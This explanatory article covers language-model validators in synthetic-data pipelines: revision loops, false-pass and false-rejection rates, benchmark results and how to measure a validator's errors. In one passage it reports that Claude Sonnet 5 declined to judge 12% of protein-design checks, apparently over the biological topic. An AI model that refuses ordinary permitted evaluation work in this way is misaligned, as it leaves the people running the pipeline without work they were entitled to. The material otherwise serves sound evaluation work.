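# Language models as validators of generated data: missed rule violations, revision loops and programmatic checks

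## How a validator loop works and what counts as a false pass

Synthetic data is data that a program produces, rather than data that people record or measure. Large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write much of it: exam questions, dialogues, patient notes, database queries. Developers train other models on these records or use them as tests. To keep bad records out, many developers use a validator loop. One language model, the generator, writes a record. The validator, which is another model or a second call to the same one, judges whether the record obeys a list of rules. The pipeline then revises or replaces any record the validator rejects. *The LLM Data Auditor* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate synthetic data, traces this "generate-evaluate-filter-refine" pattern to an earlier system called Dataflow.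 It also warns that scoring and filtering with a language model brings that model's biases into the data.

The rules here are strict, meaning each is an explicit requirement that a record either meets or breaks. Validators make mistakes in applying them, and a false pass is a record that the validator accepts even though it breaks a rule.

### The loop, step by step

People write the rules first. In *NeMo Data Designer*, Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) describe NVIDIA's open-source tool for building data-generation pipelines. They start from a "record contract", which specifies the fields to generate, the format the data's eventual user needs, and the labels that must be kept on export. They recommend a small preview run before the full one, partly to see whether the checks reject the failures the designer had in mind.

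The generator receives the rules in its prompt. The pipeline behind *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting personal information, puts all 16 hard rules and 10 worked examples into one prompt and calls the generator once per record.

The validator then gives a verdict, usually with comments. For *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) needed pairs of answers in which one satisfied every rule and the other broke a chosen few. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the answers and GPT-4.1 checked each against the full list of rules. When an answer meant to satisfy every rule failed any of them, GPT-4.1 explained the failure, and Gemini-3-Pro tried again with the question, all the rules, the failed rules, the explanation and its own draft.

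A pipeline can discard a rejected record instead of revising it and generate a new one, or it can generate more candidates than it needs and keep those that pass, which engineers call rejection sampling. In *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* (2026), a synthetic patient record is permanently discarded if it fails any of three checks.

Some records never pass, so the loop needs a cap. Li and colleagues set theirs at five rounds. Their good answers took 2.3 rounds on average. Under 3% reached the cap, and the pipeline discarded them. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), whose records are scoring guides for comparing two outputs, also allows five revisions. Of these guides, 87% passed without revision and fewer than 4% were discarded.

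The last step is the gate, where a record is either added to the dataset or kept out. The most important design choice is what gives the verdict at this step. In *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline that builds question-answering tests for companies, a language model writes the critique but ordinary code gives the verdict. This kind of code is a programmatic check, which always returns the same verdict on the same text. If a language model gives the verdict as well, the loop stops when the model accepts the record, even if the acceptance is a false pass and the record is still invalid.

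### An example record and its rules

Suppose a shop wants synthetic customer-service exchanges to train a support assistant. It asks for each one in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields. This invented record obeys every rule the shop has set:

```json
{
  "order_number": "KT-482913",
  "ticket_order_number": "KT-482913",
  "purchase_date": "2026-03-14",
  "delivery_date": "2026-03-19",
  "customer_message": "My kettle arrived with a cracked lid.",
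  "reply": "Thank you for writing to us, and I am sorry that your kettle arrived with a cracked lid. I have checked your order and can see that it reached you on 19 March. We will send a new lid today, free of charge, and it should arrive within three working days. You do not need to return the damaged part. If the new lid does not fit, please reply to this message with a photograph and we will replace the whole kettle. Thank you for your patience."
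}
```

A small edit is enough to break any of the rules:

| Kind of rule | Rule | An edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Refund" appears nowhere | Offer "a new lid or a refund" |
| Count | The reply has 80 to 120 words | Delete the sentence about returning the part: 87 words become 78 |
| Format | All six fields are present | Drop the purchase date |
| Format | An order number is two capitals, a hyphen and six digits | Write KT-48291 |
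| Agreement between fields | Both order numbers are identical | Change one to KT-482931 |
| Agreement between fields | Delivery follows purchase | Move delivery to 12 March |
| Meaning | The tone is polite | Add "as you should have noticed" |

The 78-word reply is still courteous and complete, so the error is noticeable only if someone counts the words. A mismatch between fields is hard to spot for a different reason. KT-482931 is a valid order number, and the error shows up only when someone compares it with the other field.

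Researchers classify the rules differently. *VerIF* (2025) sorts them into length, keyword, format, content and style. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, use just two groups, logic rules, which code or symbolic reasoning can check, and semantic rules, which require interpreting the text. Under their division, everything in the shop's list except politeness is a logic rule. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) likewise uses functions to check formatting, lexical and syntactic rules, and a language model to check semantic and business or legal rules. Its functions return a compliance score between 0 and 1, however, and any score of 0.5 or higher counts as compliant. A gate for strict rules can't work that way, because an order number that only partly matches is wrong.

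For rules about meaning, such as politeness, the correct verdict is itself a bit uncertain. When people labelled responses for *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of models that judge instruction following, their first round reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A later cross-check reached 0.87. A false pass on politeness therefore means that the validator accepted something careful people judged to be a violation, and those people sometimes disagree with each other.

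### Where the method came from

The revision half of the loop goes back to early 2023. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, comment on it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. GPT-4's score rose from 15 to 45 on a task that required fitting up to 30 given concepts into a sentence, but mathematics scores barely moved. ChatGPT commented "everything looks good" on 94% of its own mathematics solutions, although about a quarter were wrong, so at least three-quarters of the wrong solutions must have received that comment. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, then found that models without outside feedback struggle to repair their reasoning and sometimes make it worse. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), reviewing this work, identifies detecting errors as the main bottleneck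 and correcting them as a lesser problem, but correction also remains difficult. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use under constraints, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, corrected only 65% of its errors even with detailed feedback on each violation.

Researchers who measure instruction following tried to avoid model judges. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, objected that nobody could guarantee the judge's correctness. Their benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts built from 25 types of rule that a short program can test, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, noted that models as small as two billion parameters already scored above 80% on it. They wrote 58 new checkable rules, on which leading models of the time scored below 50%. They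 also used such checkers as rewards in training, which taught models to favour the rule over the task. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, responded by reintroducing model-judged rules about content alongside the programmatic ones, because programs can't test everything people want from a text. Their judge scored an F1 of 0.73 against human annotations (F1 combines the share of a judge's detections that are right with the share of cases it finds, and 1 is perfect). There is still no guarantee that a model judge is correct, and *RubricEval* (2026) calls the reliability of such rule-by-rule judgments largely unexplored.

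### Verdict against truth

Suppose the shop generates 1,000 records and a careful person determines whether each one follows the rules. Each record then falls into one of four cells. The numbers are invented.

| | Obeys every rule | Breaks a rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator accepts | 760 correct acceptances | 60 false passes | 820 |
| Validator rejects | 40 false rejections | 140 correct rejections | 180 |
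| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

All the basic rates come from this table.

- The violation rate, *v*, is the share of records that break a rule before any checking: 200 of 1,000, or 20%.
- The false-pass rate, *f*, is the share of rule-breaking records that the validator accepts: 60 of 200, or 30%.
- The false-rejection rate, *r*, is the share of valid records that the validator refuses: 40 of 800, or 5%.
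- Discrimination is *J* = 1 − *f* − *r*, here 0.65.
- Yield is the share of generated records that the gate admits: 820 of 1,000, or 82%.
- The residual violation rate is the share of admitted records that break a rule: 60 of 820, or 7.3%.

The same 60 records are 30% of one total, 7.3% of another and 6% of everything generated, so a published error rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. Su and colleagues, for instance, report false passes for a plain GPT-4.1 judge as 42% of all 820 test items. Only 429 of those items broke a rule, and the judge accepted 347 of the 429, so *f* is 81%.

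Terminology can also cause confusion, because papers use different names for the same error. When a validator accepts an item that breaks a rule, Su and colleagues call it a false positive. Examples in *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) treat the violation as the positive class, so the same error is a false negative.

*J* is Youden's *J*, a statistic from medical diagnosis. Collot and colleagues define it as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. With violations as the positive class, sensitivity is 1 − *f* and specificity is 1 − *r*, so the two formulas agree. *J* runs from −1 to 1. At 0 the verdicts carry no information, and below 0 reversing them would give better results. Accuracy can be high even when *J* is 0. A validator that accepts everything has *f* = 1, *r* = 0 and *J* = 0, but it judges 80% of the shop's records correctly.

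Collot and colleagues give a less extreme case with two judges and 1,000 labelled items, 83 of which are violations. The first judge is 90% accurate and misses 36 violations, while the second is 85% accurate and misses 20. Accuracy and F1 are both higher for the first judge, but *J* is higher for the second, at 0.61 compared with 0.49. Used as a gate, the first judge would admit 884 items, of which 4.1% are violations, and the second would admit 804, of which 2.5% are violations.

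The table counts whole records, so it hides one kind of mistake. A validator might reject the 78-word reply because it classifies the tone as rude. The table counts this as a correct rejection, but the validator's comment will direct the revision at the wrong problem. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges on each rule separately for a similar reason.

### What each error costs

In the simplest case, a false rejection requires one more generation. It also leaves a rejected record that can be checked later. The tool that Greco and colleagues describe keeps these records with their failed checks and scores, so a person can review them and find the good ones.

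If the validator wrongly rejects one type of record more than others, the dataset loses variety, so Greco and colleagues advise checking the mix of records again after filtering. Rewriting can also damage valid records. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) outlines a sequence in which the checker rejects a valid plan, the repair breaks it, and the checker then accepts the broken version. To account for this, the paper's model of the loop includes two more rates. The repair rate, *a*, is the chance that one revision makes an invalid record valid, and the damage rate, *d*, is the chance that one revision makes a valid record invalid.

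Reducing false rejections often increases false passes. Zhou and colleagues found that their strict program failed a reply because its required closing phrase was in bold. They added a loose version that also checks the reply without markup and without its first or last line. The loose version accepts that reply, but it can also pass one that broke its word limit.

A false pass triggers no comment or further review, and anyone who later uses the record sees the same "passed" as on every other record. All 28,683 items in the dataset of Li and colleagues had passed GPT-4.1's check. When people reviewed 100 of them, they agreed with the pipeline's labels on 92. Li and colleagues take this as confirmation of quality, but it also suggests that about 8% of the admitted items were wrong by human judgment. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. The pipeline's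 log could not have identified those eight items, because it recorded a pass for every item.

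## Which violations language-model validators miss

You can't tell from a pipeline's log which texts the validator wrongly passed, so researchers study these errors on texts whose violations they already know. They label each text by hand or build the violation in, then compare a model's verdict with the known answer. Reported miss rates range from zero to over 80%, and much of that variation depends on the kind of violation. A text written to flout a rule is easy to catch, but one that follows five rules and narrowly breaks a sixth is much harder.

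### A judge that accepted 81% of violations

Su and colleagues ran the test in which a plain GPT-4.1 judge accepted 81% of violations. Each test item pairs an instruction with an output. The instruction asks for a piece of English writing that follows two to ten rules. There are ten kinds of rule, of which eight are logic rules, such as word counts and required keywords, and two concern topic and tone. To make a violation, the researchers took an output that followed its instruction and changed the instruction so that the output no longer complied. The violations were hard to see because each rule-breaking text is a correct answer to a slightly different instruction.

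They ran five verifiers on these items, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025:

- The plain judge gets the instruction, the output and two worked examples, and gives one verdict.
- The optimised judge uses a prompt that an algorithm called GEPA has rewritten. It makes the model list the rules and check them step by step.
- The debating judge plays three roles that must reach agreement: one lists the rules, one summarises their intent and one looks for flaws in the process.
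- NSVIF, the researchers' own system, has GPT-4.1 extract the rules and write a logical formula for how they combine. For each logic rule GPT-4.1 writes a short Python program, and for each rule about topic or tone it writes a separate prompt. A solver, which is a program that evaluates logical formulas, turns the answers into one verdict.
- A reduced NSVIF keeps the formula and the solver but has no Python programs, so the model answers for every rule.

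The counts below come from the paper, and the rates follow from them.

| Verifier (all with GPT-4.1) | False passes, of 429 | False rejections, of 391 | *f* | *r* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 347 | 2 | 80.9% | 0.5% | 0.19 |
| Optimised judge | 41 | 173 | 9.6% | 44.2% | 0.46 |
| Debating judge | 117 | 60 | 27.3% | 15.3% | 0.57 |
| Reduced NSVIF, without code | 81 | 49 | 18.9% | 12.5% | 0.69 |
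| NSVIF, with code | 23 | 18 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.90 |

Of the plain judge's 84 rejections, 82 were correct. But 47% of the 736 items it accepted broke a rule, so its acceptance was little evidence that an item followed the rules.

The optimised prompt cut false passes from 347 to 41, but it also raised false rejections from 2 to 173, which is 44% of all valid items. Its *J* improved, so the judge became better at telling valid items from invalid ones, but a large part of the change came from the judge becoming stricter.

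The last two rows differ only in the Python programs, so it was the programs that removed 58 false passes and 31 false rejections. The remaining 23 false passes come from how GPT-4.1 called the programs, not from rules that were hard to judge.

GPT-4.1's false-pass rate was not unusually high. Su and colleagues also report the plain judge's precision (here, the share of accepted items that were valid) and recall (the share of valid items accepted) with five other models. The false-pass rates calculated from those figures are about 84% for GPT-4o-mini, 81% for GPT-4o, 58% for Qwen3-Max, 27% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 12% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, which may help it catch invalid items, but it also rejected about 29% of the valid ones.

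### How accuracy hides the misses

Half the items in that test break a rule. Violations are rarer in most real data, so a judge can miss many of them and still have a high accuracy score.

*MCJudgeBench*, from May 2026, has this more realistic mix and covers newer judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered 141 instructions containing 653 rules. People labelled 555 as met, 65 as broken and 33 as partly met. The judge must give each rule one of the same three labels.

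Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 85.8%. A judge that answered "yes" to everything would score 555 out of 653, or 85.0%, which is about five rules fewer. Eight of the eleven judge configurations in the benchmark, including every configuration of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored lower than that always-yes judge.

Those judges still have some use, because they find some of the 98 rules that the responses broke or only partly met, while always-yes finds none. But they also wrongly flag some rules that the responses did meet. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, and because met rules are so common, a modest rate of false flags cancels out many correct detections.

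Macro-F1 corrects for this. It averages the F1 scores of the three labels, so the 33 partly met rules weigh as much as the 555 met ones. A judge that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.92 on the "yes" label, because 85% of its answers are right and it finds every met rule. Its F1 on the other two labels is zero, so its average is about 0.31. The best judge on this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, scored 0.637, which is about twice the always-yes score but still far from 1.

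Accuracy and macro-F1 can move in opposite directions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reasoned before answering, its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 83.6% while its macro-F1 rose from 0.518 to 0.569. Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four models that *MCJudgeBench* tested with and without it, though it made three of them less consistent from run to run.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of how language models set up risk predictions, provides a real example of a judge that always says yes. The study compared its judge with the authors' own labels on 105 responses. The judge labelled every response a faithful description, and the authors agreed on 102 of them, or 97%. The judge missed all three unfaithful responses, so its false-pass rate in that sample was 100% and Cohen's kappa was 0. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that 97% agreement was no evidence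 that the judge could detect a fault.

*IF-RewardBench* avoids the problem by reporting F1 separately for rules that a response met and rules that it broke. It has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models, and the responses met 74.6% of the rules. Here are a few of its judges next to a group of people who had not helped to write the labels:

| Judge | F1 on met rules | F1 on broken rules |
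|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.151 |

On met rules, the three strongest models all score within about 0.04 of people. Their scores vary more on broken rules, where the gap between people and DeepSeek-V3.2 is about 0.25. If a paper reports one overall agreement figure for its validator, that figure mostly reflects agreement on met rules. People score 0.744 on broken rules, so not every model error there is a clear mistake.

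### How a violation gets through

Word counts are the best-documented weakness. Su and colleagues observed that GPT-4.1 tends to estimate the number of words in a text instead of counting them. If a rule requires 80 to 120 words, an estimate will catch a 40-word reply but won't reliably catch the shop's 78-word reply from the previous section.

They also saw judges accept texts for meeting the more visible rules. An output with the right topic and tone looks compliant, so the judge accepts it even though the word count is wrong. *MCJudgeBench* contains an example of a violation that is easy to miss. The instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e", and the response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." Both sentences are grammatical and the first contains no "e", but the second breaks the rule with "near", "lone" and "tree".

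Giving each rule its own verdict helps, but a judge can still pass a rule that the output only partly meets. Most of the judges in *MCJudgeBench* marked partly met rules as met more often than as partly met. When a validator has to enforce rules strictly, each of these verdicts is a false pass. Partly met rules make up a third of all the violations in the benchmark.

The evidence on which rules are hardest seems to conflict. Su and colleagues found that models struggle with counts, but the judges in *IF-RewardBench* did relatively well on numerical and format rules. They did worst, and fell furthest behind people, on style and on "situation" rules, which set a role or social context for the reply. The choice of rules probably explains much of this. Su and colleagues chose topic and tone as their semantic rules because people rarely disagree about them, which made those rules easy. *IF-RewardBench*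 includes rules that require real interpretation. Its judges are also newer, and many of them reason before answering, which gives them room to count. Its results show only that judges do worse on some other rules, so a builder can't conclude from them that a model's count is reliable.

A judge sometimes misses a violation because its input lacks the evidence needed to detect it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that was asked about the cost of adding a second floor to a house and answered that its retrieved passages didn't settle the cost. A judge that received only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge also received the passages, it identified one that gave a price range.

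Kumar and colleagues measured the effect on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of statements labelled by whether a source document supports them. They used three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold. Giving the judges the source raised their balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. Balanced accuracy is the average of 1 − *f* and 1 − *r*, so *J* is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, and it rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.55–0.59. The test dates from October 2026, and I don't expect better models to change the result, because a model can't compare a text with a document it doesn't have.

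The same thing happens when the evidence is available but the judge looks at only part of it. *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate desktop software, compared two ways of checking 120 finished tasks. A model that selected and read screenshots matched human verdicts on 95, while hand-written code that inspected the application's final state matched on 113. In a terminal, for instance, the proof of success had often scrolled out of view, so the model had to guess. A validator that gets only an excerpt of a long record runs a similar risk.

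A judge can also apply a rule exactly as written and still accept a bad record. Suppose the shop's rule is "the reply makes no false claim about the customer's kettle", and the generator writes a reply about a toaster. Read literally, the rule is satisfied, because the reply makes no claim about the kettle at all. A judge may even remark in its comments that the reply is about the wrong product and then accept it anyway. The record obeys the stated rule, so this isn't strictly a false pass. The rule is at fault, and a second rule requiring the reply to address the item in the order would fix it. Any rule that only forbids something has this weakness, since an empty or irrelevant text satisfies it.

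Judges also make the opposite mistake and apply a rule's general idea instead of its wording. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), an OpenAI model checked whether responses contained any word on a banned list. Sometimes it cited a banned word that was not in the response, and at other times it flagged a word that was in the response but not on the list. Of 18 disputed verdicts, 16 had one of these two faults. In the shop example, the judge would reject "free of charge" because the phrase suggests a refund. A program can catch the first fault by searching the response for each cited word and the second by searching the list, but a program that does both is already doing the whole check, so the model adds nothing.

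Rules with exceptions to their exceptions cause a different kind of error. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether models could decide who qualifies for a benefit or an insurance payment. Every leading model got all 43 cases right on one set of rules with several alternative routes to eligibility, but chains of exceptions were harder. In the case they failed most often, models merged two independent exemptions into one. Almost all of these errors were false rejections. However, in a later set of adversarial cases, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each accepted an applicant who did not qualify.

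### Judges that reject too much

Code review shows that language models are not lenient by nature. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) paired each of over 700 short programming tasks with a correct solution and a buggy one. Five models judged whether the code met the written requirement, without running it. One prompt required only a yes or no, another also required an explanation, and the fullest required an explanation and a corrected version whenever the answer was no.

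On the 164 tasks from HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems, GPT-4o with the yes-or-no prompt accepted 4 buggy solutions and rejected 43 correct ones. With the fullest prompt, it accepted no buggy solutions and rejected 120 correct ones. Its false-rejection rate rose from 26% to 73%, and *J* fell from 0.71 to 0.27. On MBPP, a larger set, false rejections rose from 184 to 451.

The fullest prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, and GPT-4o doesn't reason privately before it answers, so the explanation can't have helped it think through the verdict, which is the usual reason for asking a judge to explain itself. More likely, the request for a fix implied that there was something to fix. Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 of the reasons that models gave for rejecting correct code. Nearly half alleged a logic error, often without an input that would expose it, and another 14%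 cited a requirement that the task had never stated.

The effect of asking for explanations varies by model. On HumanEval, Gemini 2.0 Flash became only somewhat stricter, with its false-rejection rate rising from 26% to 34%. Mistral Small became more lenient on the same tasks, and its false-pass rate rose from 7% to 15%. The finding still matters for revision loops, which need comments and so tend to use this kind of prompt. A pipeline can ask for only the verdict in one call, then request comments in a second call for records that fail.

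Both this study and that of Su and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which erred toward leniency on writing and strictness on code. As a plain judge of writing, it accepted about 81% of violations and rejected 7% of valid texts. As a plain reviewer of code, it accepted between 2% and 11% of buggy solutions, depending on the task set, and rejected between 26% and 36% of correct ones. Leniency therefore depends on the task and the prompt as well as the model.

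Whether a validator catches an error also depends on where the error came from. In an earlier study, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4-turbo judged Java and Python functions, most of them written by language models. It accepted half of the wrong functions as correct, a much larger share than GPT-4o did in Jin and Chen's tests. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is loose. One plausible reason for the gap is that Jin and Chen's bugs were mostly inserted into working code on purpose, while the wrong functions here were real attempts at the task. A failed attempt tends to look right, at least to its author, and it may also look right to a judge that is a similar kind of system.

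In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable figures for catching violations in text. They told strong models to write one answer that obeyed a rule and another that broke it, then gave both to four judges. The judges accepted 0.7% to 1.7% of the rule-breaking answers and rejected 9% to 15% of the compliant ones. The plain GPT-4.1 judge showed nearly the opposite pattern of errors.

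Three features of the test make it easier than a real validation gate. First, the violations came from models told to break a rule, and such models usually break it plainly. Second, Canaverde and colleagues had discarded rules on which judges often disagreed, and three of the four judges under test had done that filtering. Third, the researchers inspected only some of the answers by hand, so some answers counted as obedient may have broken their rule, in which case the judges were right to reject them. The result is good evidence that judges catch blatant violations of clear rules, but a generator instructed to comply produces few such violations.

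### Judges from the second half of 2026

Language-model validators have improved most at catching violations of rules that a tool can measure. In *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?*, Alpman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) tested six judges in November, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The judges checked protein sequences against rules about properties such as electric charge, and could call the tools that compute these properties. Over 1,900 checks per judge, every judge caught every violation on which it gave a verdict. Only GPT-5.6 Luna raised false alarms, which made up 5.4% of its rejections. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to judge 12% of the cases, presumably because of the biological subject, so a pipeline needs a rule for handling records that get no verdict.

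This is a large improvement on 347 misses in 429, but it is mostly due to the tools. Alpman and colleagues chose rules that the tools could measure, and the reference labels came from code that checks the same properties. A judge that calls the right tool and reads its output correctly will therefore agree with the labels. They did not test judges without tools, so the result doesn't show whether newer models have stopped estimating. Another result suggests they haven't. When most of the same models wrote sequences without tools, between 13% and 27% of their outputs broke at least one rule, compared with almost none when they had tools.

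*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey from the same month, describes this use of interpreters, solvers and checkers as a way to replace judgments of plausibility with a definite pass or fail. If a program can test a strict rule, though, the pipeline could run that program directly. Alpman and colleagues also found that the judges made more tool calls than the checks required. A model with tools is useful when someone has to work out which check a rule needs, and that work can be done once, before generation begins.

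Judges have also become accurate when they are given the correct answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (October 2026), Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten recent models 600 very difficult exam questions, each with a candidate answer and the verified one. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. That figure may be slightly too high, because for 553 of the questions the "true" label was the verdict shared by at least 90% of the judge configurations, so an error made by nearly all the judges would count as correct.

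Vaugrante and Hagendorff define a judge's leniency as the share of its errors that are false passes. More detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by as much as 56.1 points, while accuracy hardly changed. So when two judges are each wrong on 3.5% of records, one can err mostly by letting bad records into the dataset and the other mostly by rejecting good ones. Jin and Chen found the same sensitivity to the prompt in older models, and it persists in the current generation.

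Language-model validators often lean towards acceptance. *UDHRBench* (2026), which compares model judges with people on whether responses respect human rights, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. Fanar's ratio of misses to false flags was as high as twenty to one, but adding worked examples to the prompt reduced it to about five to one. ChatGPT made more false flags than misses under every prompt. These comparisons use counts of errors rather than error rates, so they depend partly on how many violations the test contained.

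A judge's errors also depend on which model did the work. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested three judges on code changes that AI agents had submitted to fix real software bugs. The judges could not run anything, and their verdicts were checked against the projects' own tests. Each judge was used to compare 20 pairs of older and newer agent versions, for 60 comparisons in total. In 32, the judge's error rates differed enough between the two versions to detectably distort the comparison. In eight, the judge's verdicts alone indicated an improvement that the test results could not establish.

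Li also found that the judges accepted more failed changes from stronger agents than from weaker ones. In a follow-up with eight more agent configurations on the same 250 bugs, more capable agents tended to have higher false-pass rates, with an average correlation of 0.94 between the two rankings. The study is observational, but *IF-RewardBench* found a similar pattern, as its judges had more trouble ranking responses from stronger models. A better generator breaks fewer rules, and its remaining violations are closer to compliance. A team that upgrades its generator but keeps its validator may therefore see the violation rate fall while the false-pass rate rises.

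## Measuring a validator's error rates before relying on it

A validator's error rates depend on the rules, the prompt and the generator, so rates from someone else's pipeline are a poor guide. Anyone building a pipeline has to measure *f* and *r* on its own records, in roughly this order:

1. Collect records in which the generator broke a rule on its own, and plant more violations by editing valid records, one broken rule at a time.
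2. Have people label every record against every rule, or use a trusted program where the rule allows it.
3. Run the validator on the labelled records and compute *f* and *r* for each rule.
4. Repeat the runs, then vary the prompt slightly, and count the verdicts that change.
5. After generation, check a random sample of the accepted records.

### Building the labelled set

Natural violations come from a preview run, in which people label a random batch of records exactly as the generator first wrote them. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) requires, as a general rule, that a team record what a model produced before any other component acts on it. The validator's error rates can change on revised records, so the team must measure them separately there.

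The same paper describes a test in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for stacking blocks. GPT-4 rejected only 1 of the 55 valid plans, so *r* was 2%, but it accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so *f* was 84%. Of the 92 plans it accepted, 54 were valid.

Natural violations of some rules are rare. If 1% of the shop's records have a delivery date before the purchase date, 1,000 labelled records will contain only about ten examples. The builder can create more by taking valid records and breaking a single rule in each. If the validator accepts an edited record, it has clearly missed a violation of that rule. The builder can then use the unedited originals to measure *r*.

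Even a small edit can introduce a second error. Moving the shop's delivery date to 12 March breaks the date rule, but the reply still mentions 19 March. A validator might reject the record because of that mismatch without comparing the delivery date with the purchase date, and the test would wrongly count the rejection as a catch. Changing the date in the reply as well removes the mismatch.

Some records should also get edits that break no rules, to test whether the validator reacts to any sign of editing. For *MCJudgeBench*, GPT-5 mini reworded or rearranged responses in ways meant to leave every label unchanged, and people checked the results. They kept 201 of 282 and rejected the rest, mostly because responses under tight rules left little room for a meaningful change. Edits written by a model therefore need checking before they enter the test set.

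The people who label records shouldn't see the validator's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tests whether the titles that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. Its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases labels towards that verdict. This bias makes a validator look more accurate than it is.

A more basic limit of planted violations is that they cover only the errors someone thought to plant. Natural violations may also be subtler, as with the inserted bugs and real failed attempts in the previous section, although nobody seems to have measured the difference directly. Planting near misses helps, such as replies of 78 and 121 words instead of 40, but the builder should still report *f* separately for planted and natural violations. The builder can reject a validator because its *f* on planted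 violations is high, but shouldn't trust one just because that *f* is low.

### How many violating records to test

How precisely a test measures *f* depends on the number of violating records it contains, not on the size of the whole set. If 20% of records break a rule, a random batch of 300 contains only about 60 that the validator could wrongly pass.

Suppose the validator catches all 60. A validator with false-pass rate *f* catches *n* independent violations in a row with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *f* gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence. For 60 violations the answer is 4.9%, and for 300 it is 1.0%. Dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same results. If the validator misses a few, the bound rises quickly:

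| Misses | Upper bound on *f*, 60 violations tested | Upper bound on *f*, 300 violations tested |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 2.6% |

Each of these bounds applies to a single rule. The shop has seven rules, so it needs 420 violating records, 60 for each rule, to show that *f* is below about 5% for every rule. The records also have to differ from one another, because sixty edits of the same kettle complaint amount to far fewer than sixty independent tests.

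### Repeated runs and changed prompts

A validator may give a different verdict when it checks the same record again. The judges in *MCJudgeBench* labelled every rule five times at temperature 1, a setting that lets a model's output vary. The share of rules whose label changed at least once ranged from 2.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning to 35.4% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. When Haiku reasoned before answering, its share rose to 14.1%, even though its accuracy improved.

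*MCJudgeBench* also changed the prompt without changing the task, by reordering the rules, reformatting them or moving sections around. It turned random variation off for this test, so any difference came from the prompt. Between 2.9% and 10.5% of labels changed. Llama's figure rose to 27.6% when the count included answers that the software could not parse, so a pipeline also needs a predetermined way to handle unreadable verdicts.

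An average score can hide this kind of instability. For *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual lists, a judge rescored the answers of three models five times. Each model's average score moved by at most 0.0017 between runs, yet only 86% to 90% of individual answers got the same score every time. *ListQA* calls its metric highly reproducible, which is reasonable for a benchmark meant to compare models. But a gate acts on each record separately, so a borderline record may get in on one run and not on the next.

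Running a validator repeatedly on the same records also shows whether its errors are random or consistent. Suppose two validators both have an *f* of 20%. The first misses any given violation at random one time in five. Requiring three passes in a row lowers its false-pass rate to 0.8%, though with an *r* of 5% per run, false rejections rise to about 14%. The second always misses the same fifth of violations, perhaps every reply that is two words short. Its false-pass rate stays at 20% however many passes are required, because it gives the same verdict on a record every time.

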